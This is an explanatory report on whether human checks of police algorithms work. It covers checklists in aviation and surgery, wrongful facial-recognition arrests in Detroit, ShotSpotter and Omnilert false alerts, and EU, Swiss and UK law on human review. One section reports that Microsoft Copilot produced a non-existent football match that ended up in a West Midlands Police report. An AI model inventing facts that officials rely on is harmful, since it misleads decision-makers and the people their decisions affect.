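Questions that combine two checks also cause problems. The answer "set and checked" for the hydraulics covered switches on one panel and gauges on another, and some pilots looked only at the switches. The burglary question about whether anyone saw or identified the burglar has a similar weakness. A neighbour who glimpsed a figure in the dark gives the police much less information than one who knows the burglar's name, so these should be separate questions.

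Someone noticed 10 of the 13 forgotten checklists, but only one of the 48 occasions when pilots skipped the earlier checks. A police supervisor would likewise easily spot a missing form, but would struggle to tell whether the operator had looked anything up before completing it.

Seniority also mattered. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28 per cent of the deviations made by the first officer flying, while first officers who were monitoring corrected only 12 per cent of the captain's. The observer couldn't tell whether the first officers had missed the rest or had noticed them and kept quiet.

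The pilots were less careless than these figures make them sound. One airline's checklists contained 197 items, and the crews averaged only 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. Dismukes and Berman estimate that errors occurred on well under 1 per cent of opportunities. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of all deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard.

The study relied on a single observer and included no flights without checklists, so it is better evidence of how these checks fail than of how many accidents they prevent. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) covers 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and didn't catch the omission with the checklist. Accident records have a similar limitation,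 because they leave out the flights on which a checklist did catch such an omission.

### Different results in surgery

Surgical studies have measured whether patients do better after hospitals introduce a checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team stops to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the use of antibiotics before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards.

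*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison, using 109,341 operations from before 101 hospitals adopted checklists and 106,370 from after.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Haynes and colleagues: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
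| Urbach and colleagues: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. The checklist may have helped a little there, but it is very unlikely to have halved the death rate.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the list. From July 2010, hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations, but Leape, a Harvard public health researcher, doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff completed the list for only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. That result probably exaggerates the list's benefit, since a team may leave it unfinished because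 the patient is in critical condition.

How hospitals introduced the list may also have mattered. Each hospital in the international study had a local leader, who learned where existing practice was weak before introducing the list and training staff. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or took some other special measure, so a complete lack of preparation can't explain the result.

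A checklist may also help more where it changes what people do. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 per cent. At one hospital, it rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Hospitals that already gave antibiotics correctly had less room to improve.

This can't be the whole explanation. Another of the eight hospitals carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of its patients, both before and after the change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better communication could have caused the fall, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

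Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement didn't depend on whether study personnel were in the operating room. But staff could have known about the study even when its personnel were absent, so this finding doesn't rule out the effect.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with. About 61 per cent had outpatient operations, compared with about 10 per cent in the international study. But even among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was not a significant change.

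Finally, hospitals that see an improvement may be more likely to publish their results. The Ontario study avoided this bias by including nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, none of them a randomised trial.

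A checklist probably helps when it leads people to do something they would otherwise have left out. A checklist question about arrests will add nothing if burglary operators already call the investigators about every alert, but it might stop several faulty alerts if they never call. But an operator who notices that a burglary time is missing may have no way to find it out, whereas a surgical team that notices an antibiotic hasn't been given can usually give it.

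### Faults that the list can't catch

A checklist can cover only the problems its writers have thought of. None of the six questions would prompt an operator to notice that the software had mapped a burglary to the wrong suburb. The department could add a question after discovering such a fault, but operators may rush through the list if it keeps growing. An open question at the end, such as "Does anything else here not fit?", would let operators raise problems that the other questions don't cover.

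An operator can also copy an error from the record into the checklist. Suppose the officer in the earlier example had picked "bedroom" from a menu when the burglar had actually broken into the cellar. The operator would read that entry and confirm that the burglar had targeted the living area. The completed checklist would then add no new evidence for the alert. If the operator wrote down the source of each answer, a colleague could see whether it came from the original record or somewhere else.

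The checklist also doesn't help when a wrong entry, such as "levered" for a drilled window, has prevented an alert. An operator could look for such cases by occasionally picking a few burglaries that produced no alert and asking the reporting officers how the burglar got in.

### What software can test

PRECOBS already marks missing values in yellow. Software could also flag a burglary dated after the victim reported it, or one recorded as ending before it began. It could calculate the burglary's minimum and maximum age and warn the operator when more than 72 hours may have passed. It could flag map coordinates outside the police district.

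An impossible date is a good reason to hold an alert until someone corrects the record. A missing value should usually produce only a warning, because the alert may still be sound. If the software required every field to be filled, busy officers might enter false values just to move on, and these are harder to spot than blanks.

Software can also monitor the number of alerts. The two Baden-Württemberg headquarters together received about 0.92 alerts a day. If alerts arrived independently and at a constant rate, five or more would arrive on the same day only about once a year. A week with no alerts would be rarer still, with a probability of about one in 640. Such a week could mean that burglary reports had stopped reaching the program, a fault that reviewing individual alerts would not reveal.

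Real burglaries are more common in winter and often come in clusters, so these simple calculations would produce too many warnings in December and too few in June. The software should compare each day's total with the same season in earlier years. Even then, it can't easily distinguish six alerts in one morning caused by a busy gang from six caused by a file that someone imported twice, so an analyst has to look at the records.

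People also need to answer the questions about inside jobs and witnesses, because the answers depend on what happened and how believable an account is. Software could search the officers' notes for words such as "cellar" or "ex-husband", but "the ex-husband was abroad" would also match. It could also check the database for an arrest, but someone would still have to phone to find out about an arrest that nobody had entered.

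Automatic tests can fail without anyone noticing. Dismukes and Berman describe an airliner that took off from Madrid in August 2008 with its flaps in the wrong position. The automatic warning that should have alerted the pilots didn't sound. If operators rely on software to catch impossible dates, someone should regularly enter one in a test record and check that the warning appears.

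## What happened when human checks failed in live police systems?

The best-documented failures come from software such as facial recognition and gunshot detection, rather than from burglary alerts. A faulty burglary alert usually sends a patrol to a quiet street, and nobody investigates the error. If police arrest the wrong person or keep a crowd out of a stadium, courts and inspectors ask who approved the decision, and their inquiries leave a better record of what went wrong.

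### Three reviewers and the wrong woman

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs and lists the closest matches. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains that the right person may be anywhere on the list or missing from it. An examiner has to decide whether any candidate on the list is worth pursuing. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, filed the brief in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

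Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for shoplifting he had nothing to do with. They had no policy on facial recognition software when they used it in his case, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The department later required a second analyst to corroborate the first one's choice and a supervisor to approve it before a detective received the lead. It also stopped using the software for minor thefts.

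Woodruff's arrest came after these changes. In January 2023, a man reported that he had been with a woman he barely knew shortly before an armed man took his car. The investigating officer sent the Crime Intelligence Unit petrol station camera images of a woman. The search produced 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An examiner picked Woodruff from them, a second analyst reviewed that choice and the unit's executive manager confirmed it.

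All three were wrong, and having them work separately might not have helped. They could judge whether two faces looked alike, but a strong resemblance would mislead each of them in the same way. Adding more reviewers can't solve correlated misses of this kind.

The next check was a photo lineup. The victim picked Woodruff and said he was sure, having spent hours with the woman. The ACLU argues that the search had tainted the identification, so it was not independent evidence. Software had selected Woodruff from a database because she resembled the suspect, while a person had chosen the other five photos. A witness who picks the closest likeness will therefore tend to pick the software's candidate, guilty or not. The ACLU was arguing for one side, but its reasoning holds for any lineup built around a computer's best match.

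A police captain then approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant. According to the ACLU, only the search and the lineup tied Woodruff to the crime, so these approvals gave the case more authority without adding evidence. Police had another way to test the lead. The day before the lineup, they had arrested a man driving the stolen car, who identified the woman in a picture as "Trinidad" and said she was his Facebook friend.

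Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. As soon as the investigating officer saw her, the officer realised that Woodruff couldn't be the suspect, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. The officer told a superior and a magistrate, but the magistrate said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. The police released Woodruff at 7 p.m. She went to a hospital, where staff treated her for contractions, and left at about 3 a.m. The charges remained until 7 March.

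In August 2025, the judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that her lawyer planned to appeal.

### What Detroit changed

Detroit settled Williams's case in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

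The settlement keeps the second examiner and the supervisor and adds rules about evidence. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence besides the software's match links the suspect to the crime. Police can no longer make an arrest based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

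Whoever shows the photos to the witness must not know which one is the suspect, and must show them one at a time. The lineup also can't include the photo the software found. That last rule would not have helped Woodruff, because the police had already used another photo of her, a mug shot from 2015.

A new form tells reviewers how many other photos of the same person were in the database. If the database held six photos of a woman and the search returned only one, the software failed to match the other five, which suggests that the one match may be due more to the lighting or the angle than to her identity. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), this information must go to the prosecutor if charges follow, so a defence lawyer may see it too.

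As written, these rules would have prevented Woodruff's arrest, but their effect depends largely on what commanders accept as independent evidence. The form has boxes for DNA matches, phone records and "Witness Statements", among others. Because a lineup identification is also a witness statement, a hurried detective might tick that box for the evidence the rule excludes.

The settlement binds only Detroit. In Florida, a man named Dillon is suing over his arrest for an incident involving a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer treated Dillon's appearance on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification and left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application. If Dillon's allegations are accurate, the officer skipped the further investigation that Detroit now requires.

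### Overruling the software on gunfire

ShotSpotter is a commercial system that listens for gunfire through sensors on utility poles and street lights. An algorithm classifies each loud bang, and employees in Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area then decide whether it was a gunshot.

Associated Press reporters obtained the company's confidential manual for these reviewers. The manual has them consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether its pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they are 100 per cent certain, according to *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. If the audio is compelling enough, reviewers may let it override everything else, according to the Arizona Daily Star's version of the story.

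A reviewer can be certain and still be wrong, especially about a short recording of a distant bang. But under the rule, the final decision depends on what the reviewer thinks they heard, which is the part a colleague would find hardest to check afterwards.

ShotSpotter's reviewers change the software's reports nearly 10 per cent of the time, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports*. Techdirt, which is critical of the company, also accuses employees of altering findings to suit the police. ShotSpotter replies that its data on millions of incidents prove that human review adds accuracy. The 10 per cent figure can't settle this because, like the acceptance rates for burglary alerts, it doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

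A reviewer who changes "gunshot" to "firework" may keep police away from a shooting, while the opposite change sends armed officers to a firework. Vice reported a change from "firework" to "gunshot", and IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* describes the dispute that followed. ShotSpotter denied altering evidence to fit a police account and said the discrepancies in one case were standard procedure.

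In Chicago, prosecutors relied on ShotSpotter evidence to charge a 64-year-old man with shooting a passenger he had driven to hospital. A camera had supposedly recorded his car at the place and time of the sound ShotSpotter detected. His lawyers objected that the company had modified the sound's coordinates, according to the ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence before a court could examine the software's source code and the science behind it.

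One lawyer involved said that nobody outside the company had ever been able to audit the technology. ShotSpotter disputed this and pointed out that courts in 20 states had admitted its evidence in more than 190 cases. But admitting evidence only allows a jury to hear it and doesn't measure how often it is wrong. The June 2025 appeal ruling on a disputed police shooting in Rochester didn't measure this either. *Court to ShotSpotter Critics* (Clark and Dooher), written by the company's chief executive and a colleague, presents that ruling as a vindication and calls it "sharp" and "unambiguous".

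Police reports aren't a reliable test either. Officers may find no cartridge cases because someone picked them up first, and any they do find may come from an earlier shooting. Without knowing what made the sound, nobody can tell whether the software or the person who overruled it was right.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to look for guns in footage from more than 7,000 security cameras. In October 2025, it mistook a student's bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School for a gun.

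The reviewers caught the mistake. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* prints the school system's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a school safety official from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
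| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that the principal didn't know about the cancellation. Her call came at least 11 minutes after it. By the time the message reached patrol officers, it had become "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to a police statement to a local broadcaster quoted by ABC 17 News. The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and they found the empty bag.

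The reviewers had cancelled the alert in Omnilert, but the principal raised it by telephone, and the program couldn't stop a call made outside it. Police patrols responded even though the department's own representative had helped to cancel the alert.

Omnilert expressed regret and blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. The school system said retraining was needed, according to The Baltimore Banner, and the police defended their response. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert led officers to search Parkville High School, where they found no weapon (WMAR, *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*).

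Retraining might remind a principal to look for a cancellation before calling anyone. But the school system already sent cancellations to administrators, and that didn't ensure that she saw this one. The school's police officer could ask the reviewers for their verdict before calling the precinct. Another option would be to wait for the reviewers' decision before telling administrators anything. That would have delayed the alert by about two minutes here, which is serious if the gun is real.

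Burglary alerts avoid this problem at first, because nobody writes a memo until the operator has accepted the alert. It can still arise later if, for example, the police catch the burglar on the second day of a seven-day alert. The operator then has to withdraw a memo that has already gone through a planning unit and a local station to the patrols. If the correction goes only to the planning unit, officers could keep working from the old memo for the rest of the week.

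### The match that never took place

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, met on 16 October 2025 to discuss Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On the recommendation of West Midlands Police, it advised that no visiting supporters should receive tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report and promised to reconsider the decision from the beginning.

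The report, dated 24 October, said that Maccabi had played West Ham in November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who examines how well police forces work.

The invented match first appeared in the police evidence eight days after the group had given its advice, so it could have influenced only the second look, after which the ban remained. This chronology contradicts the common account that the match caused the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), itself an AI-generated summary, gives that account.

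Some of the main police claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam may also have come from a Copilot query, according to confidential evidence cited in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The police regarded that disorder as the "tipping point" for the ban. Outsiders can't examine the confidential evidence, and Cooke's letter attributes only the West Ham match to AI.

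Several people who could have stopped the false match did not. The silver commander, the officer in charge of planning for the match, wrote the report, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force had apparently approved it. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report never went through it, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The advisory group's chair had asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

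Anyone could have caught this error without special training by looking up the football result. The claim looked plausible to the senior officers who approved the report, and apparently nobody asked where it had come from.

People introduced similar errors without AI. The report said that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but Dutch commanders told Cooke that the number was 1,200. They recalled mentioning 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch records described someone throwing a Maccabi supporter into a canal. An officer had taken handwritten notes of the conversation with the Dutch police but threw them away after writing them up in an email, so nobody could check the email against the original notes.

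Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police case. The errors about Amsterdam mostly made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous, which fitted what the force already believed. The Home Affairs Committee said the police might have heard a different view if they had consulted local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke and the committee that the force had not used AI. He later admitted that it had, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports. More than ten weeks after the report, he still couldn't correctly say where one of its claims had come from.

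The home secretary announced in January 2026 that she had lost confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He is no longer chief constable. The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot, according to the OECD summary. In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026), but an investigation is not a finding of misconduct.

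### Different breaks, different repairs

The obvious response to a failed check is to add another reviewer, but that would have done little in most of these cases.

| Case | Where the check broke | A more promising repair |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Reviewers agreed with the software's error | Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face |
| ShotSpotter | Staff may have replaced a correct result with a wrong one, but this remains disputed | A record of the original result and the reason for each change |
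| Baltimore County | A correct verdict didn't reach the person who called for help | A check of the alert's status before anyone calls the police |
| West Midlands | Nobody checked the source of a claim | A source next to every factual claim, which someone has opened |

An extra reviewer would have added little in Detroit, where they would have compared the same two faces, or in Baltimore County, where three people were already right. In West Midlands, another reader could have looked up the football match, but only if they understood their job as checking facts rather than approving a document.

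These cases show how checks can fail, but not how often they do, because reporters don't write about false alerts that reviewers cancel. The British violence model that its developers withdrew before any police force used it also received far less attention than the invented football match.

Some serious failures also stay hidden. Woodruff was the sixth person in the United States to report a false accusation based on facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Michigan. Police departments in 15 states gave the Washington Post records of more than 1,000 investigations that had used the technology, and they had routinely failed to tell defendants about it, according to the ACLU brief. Dividing six by 1,000 would not give an error rate, because the two numbers cover different places and periods, and because someone who never learns that software picked them out can't report it.

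Detroit's settlement requires the police to produce a better count by going through their log of facial recognition requests since February 2017 and examining every case up to August 2023 in which a lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. The audit therefore starts from a known total. However, it checks whether independent evidence supported each arrest, so even a complete audit would not show how many arrests were of the wrong person.

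## What does the law require of human review?

EU law probably doesn't require anyone to check a burglary alert before it reaches a patrol, because the alert is about a street rather than a person. The strictest rules on human review apply when software helps to decide something about a particular person, such as whether a face matches a suspect's.

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The companies that supply high-risk systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) have extra duties. The Act applies to the German police but not to the Swiss or British police.

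### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

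Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can meet it and still follow wrong advice. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had been taught about automation errors still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. A regulator could argue that such a reviewer isn't overseeing the system "effectively", but Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer may miss.

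The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a police force, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst who has taken a course but isn't allowed to reject a result would therefore not meet the requirement. The article doesn't set a length for the training, and deployers can organise their own staff as they choose when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

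Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and "sufficiently representative". This wording applies more clearly to missing reports, as in a neighbourhood where few victims report burglaries, than to a single error, as when an officer enters "levering" for a drilled window, because one wrong code hardly changes how representative a database is. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs may show who approved a result and when, but Article 26 doesn't require the reviewer to record why.

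### Two people for a face match

The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The word "separately" suggests that a countersignature isn't enough, but the article doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, it can also be enough for the system to log the two verifications.

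Three people approved the wrong match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit, and that procedure would probably have satisfied Article 14(5). Unlike Detroit's later settlement, the article doesn't require any evidence besides the match.

The police may not have to follow the two-person rule. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception has to be made in law, so a national parliament could grant it but a police force couldn't.

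Article 26 has further rules for facial recognition on recorded images. To search for a suspect or a convicted person, the police need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. A search like the one that produced Woodruff's name might fall under that exception.

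The police must record every such search in the case file, and they can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone. The second rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented Woodruff's arrest either, because the police also had the lineup identification.

### Where burglary forecasts fall

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban doesn't prohibit crime forecasting in general. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude place-based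 predictions from the ban, though the law firm Freshfields notes that the police must not use the location data to profile a person.

Place-based forecasts also seem to fall outside the high-risk list in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, excludes systems that predict where and when crimes are likely without linking the prediction to identifiable people, and gives burglary risk in a neighbourhood as an example. It also excludes programs that connect crimes by time, place and method and then issue alerts, which comes close to describing PRECOBS.

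These examples come from draft guidelines, so the Commission could still change them, and a court could disagree with them. But they follow the wording of the list, which refers to the risk of a "natural person" offending or becoming a victim. The exclusion would no longer apply if a department changed its program to predict which known burglar was likely to offend in an area. The program would then be high-risk, or illegal if it relied on profiling alone.

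The same page excludes software that detects gunshots or weapons. Systems like ShotSpotter and Omnilert would therefore not count as high-risk under these entries, although a false weapon alert can send armed officers to a student holding a bag of crisps. The classification depends much more on whether the software assesses people than on what the police do with the result.

The Act may not cover some burglary programs. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. The triggers in PRECOBS look like such rules, but the program also runs a simulation on past burglaries to select its alert areas, so its status is uncertain.

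If a burglary program does count as AI, the department still has a general duty concerning what its staff know about AI. The Act originally required deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires deployers only to take measures that support the development of that knowledge, and a short course might well be enough.

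### A later deadline

The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the amendment moved it to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, still gives the new date, as does Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from November.

Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Legal 500 warns against expecting another extension, because the new date doesn't depend on when the remaining standards are finished.

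Police forces may have longer to comply for systems they already use. The Act covers a high-risk system that is in service before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Eduverse's copy of the amended text. A force that starts using facial recognition in November 2027 might therefore have until August 2030 to comply with the two-person rule, if its national law keeps that rule for the police.

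### Data quality and automated decisions

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs, through each country's own legislation, how police in the EU handle personal data. Switzerland also adopted the directive because the country belongs to the Schengen area. A burglary program can come under the directive even though it names no suspects, since a victim's address may identify the victim.

Article 7 of the directive requires the police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. For example, they would record a drill hole in a window as a fact and the claim that a professional made it as an assessment. They must also verify the quality of data as far as practicable before passing it on, and include the information the receiving authority needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current it is. If the data turns out to be wrong, the police must tell the recipient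 without delay.

Burglary memos usually include no information about how reliable the record is. Adding a note such as "time uncertain, residents away all weekend" would serve the purpose of Article 7, but the requirement to include such information refers to a receiving authority, so it may not cover a memo from an analyst to a station in the same force.

Article 11 of the directive prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene.

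Sending a patrol to a street is hardly a decision of this kind, and an officer who then stops a passer-by makes that decision personally. So Article 11 doesn't seem to require an operator, though all 11 departments in *Criminal Futures* chose to keep one. It also doesn't specify how much work a reviewer has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

### The passenger-data judgment

The EU Court of Justice was much more specific about human review in June 2022, in case C-817/19. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each match before the unit passes it on.

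The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of every six people the system matched had been matched wrongly. It held that the system's suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly, but did not strike the system down because of these errors.

If software flagged 600 people, reviewers would have cleared at least 500. The figure is good evidence that the software made many errors. But like the acceptance rates for burglary alerts, it doesn't show how often the reviewers were right.

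The judgment nevertheless requires countries to give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a matched person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated processing didn't discriminate. The unit must document the reviews so that someone can later verify their lawfulness. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

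The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. It was concerned that people might be unable to explain why such a system had produced a match, which would make both human review and a legal challenge difficult.

The judgment applies to passenger data, so burglary analysts don't have to follow it, but doing so would change their work considerably. The two operators who disagreed about alerts with a witness could no longer each follow their own view, because the Court wanted a uniform practice. Burglary operators should currently approve an alert unless they know something that clearly contradicts it. Under the judgment, they could approve one only if their review produced grounds for reasonable suspicion, which is the rule for a passenger unit passing on a match. The stricter rule is reasonable for passenger data, since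 a wrong match can lead the police to question or detain a traveller.

### Zurich's two kinds of software

The cantonal parliament in Zurich, where police have used PRECOBS, has been revising the police law. The Kantonsrat's *Polizeigesetz (PolG)* (2026), in its draft of 5 March 2026, distinguishes "simple" analysis systems, which follow rules set by people, from "intelligent" ones, which derive results on their own. Voters could still demand a referendum on the changes.

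The police could use intelligent systems on sensitive personal data only if there were serious signs of a major offence or a danger to someone's life. Staff specially trained on the system would have to check whether its results were correct, and the police would have to log its use. This duty to check is clearer than the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mainly concerns what reviewers must be able to do.

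A separate section covers software for detecting and preventing serial crime, which would include burglary series. It allows only simple systems and gives only crime analysts access to them, but doesn't require the analysts to check the results. If PRECOBS counts as simple, an analyst would have to run it, but could legally approve every alert without reading it.

The boundary between simple and intelligent systems was controversial. According to the Kantonsrat's *Polizeigesetz, Datenbearbeitung* (2026), the record of a February debate, Zurich's government had revised its proposal after Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court struck down parts of Lucerne's police law. Leandra Columberg, a Social Democrat, argued that the court had treated only systems with manual data entry as simple, and that the government had invented a different definition. The canton's data protection commissioner considered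 the revised proposal lawful but suggested more safeguards for intelligent systems. A parliamentary committee backed the bill by ten votes to five.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. A police decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An officer who approves every risk score without reading the file would probably fail this test, but the law doesn't specify how much reading is enough.

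The police may make automated decisions that seriously affect people, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data. They must normally inform the person, who can object and ask for a human to intervene. They can skip these steps where necessary, for example to protect an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, but this may happen only after the decision has caused harm. Like the EU directive, these rules concern decisions about people and would rarely apply to a burglary alert.

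### What departments can decide for themselves

| Rule | Human review | Second person | Written reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from December 2027, later for some existing systems | Only for remote biometric identification, and national law can exempt the police | Not required by Articles 14 and 26 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Required for decisions that seriously affect a person, unless a law allows automation with a right to human intervention | Not required | Not required |
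| Passenger-data judgment | Required for every match | Not required | Records must allow a check of lawfulness |
| Zurich draft, intelligent systems using sensitive data | Required | Not required | Not required, but the police must log use |
| Zurich draft, simple systems for serial crime | Not required, though only crime analysts have access | Not required | Not required |
| UK rules for the police | Usually available on request after a significant automated decision | Not required | Not required |

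None of these rules would require a department to keep the four-eyes rule or the checklist for burglary alerts, or to make operators give reasons for rejecting an alert. A German state's police law or an internal order could require more. Without such a requirement, a short-staffed department could drop all three and also let the software send alerts straight to the stations.

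## How can a police department test whether its checks work?

The burglaries that follow an alert are a poor guide to how well the operator reviewed it, so a department needs other tests.

### A quiet week proves little

In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts that the police never act on, so that extra patrols don't affect the result, 20 are faulty. About a third of the sound alerts are followed by another burglary, as with the withheld automatic alerts in Baden-Württemberg. One in ten of the faulty alerts is also followed by another burglary, by coincidence.

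| | Another burglary | Quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sound alerts | 27 | 53 |
| 20 faulty alerts | 2 | 18 |

Before the week begins, each of these alerts has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. After a quiet week, the chance is 18 in 71, or 25 per cent, so the department has learned very little about that alert.

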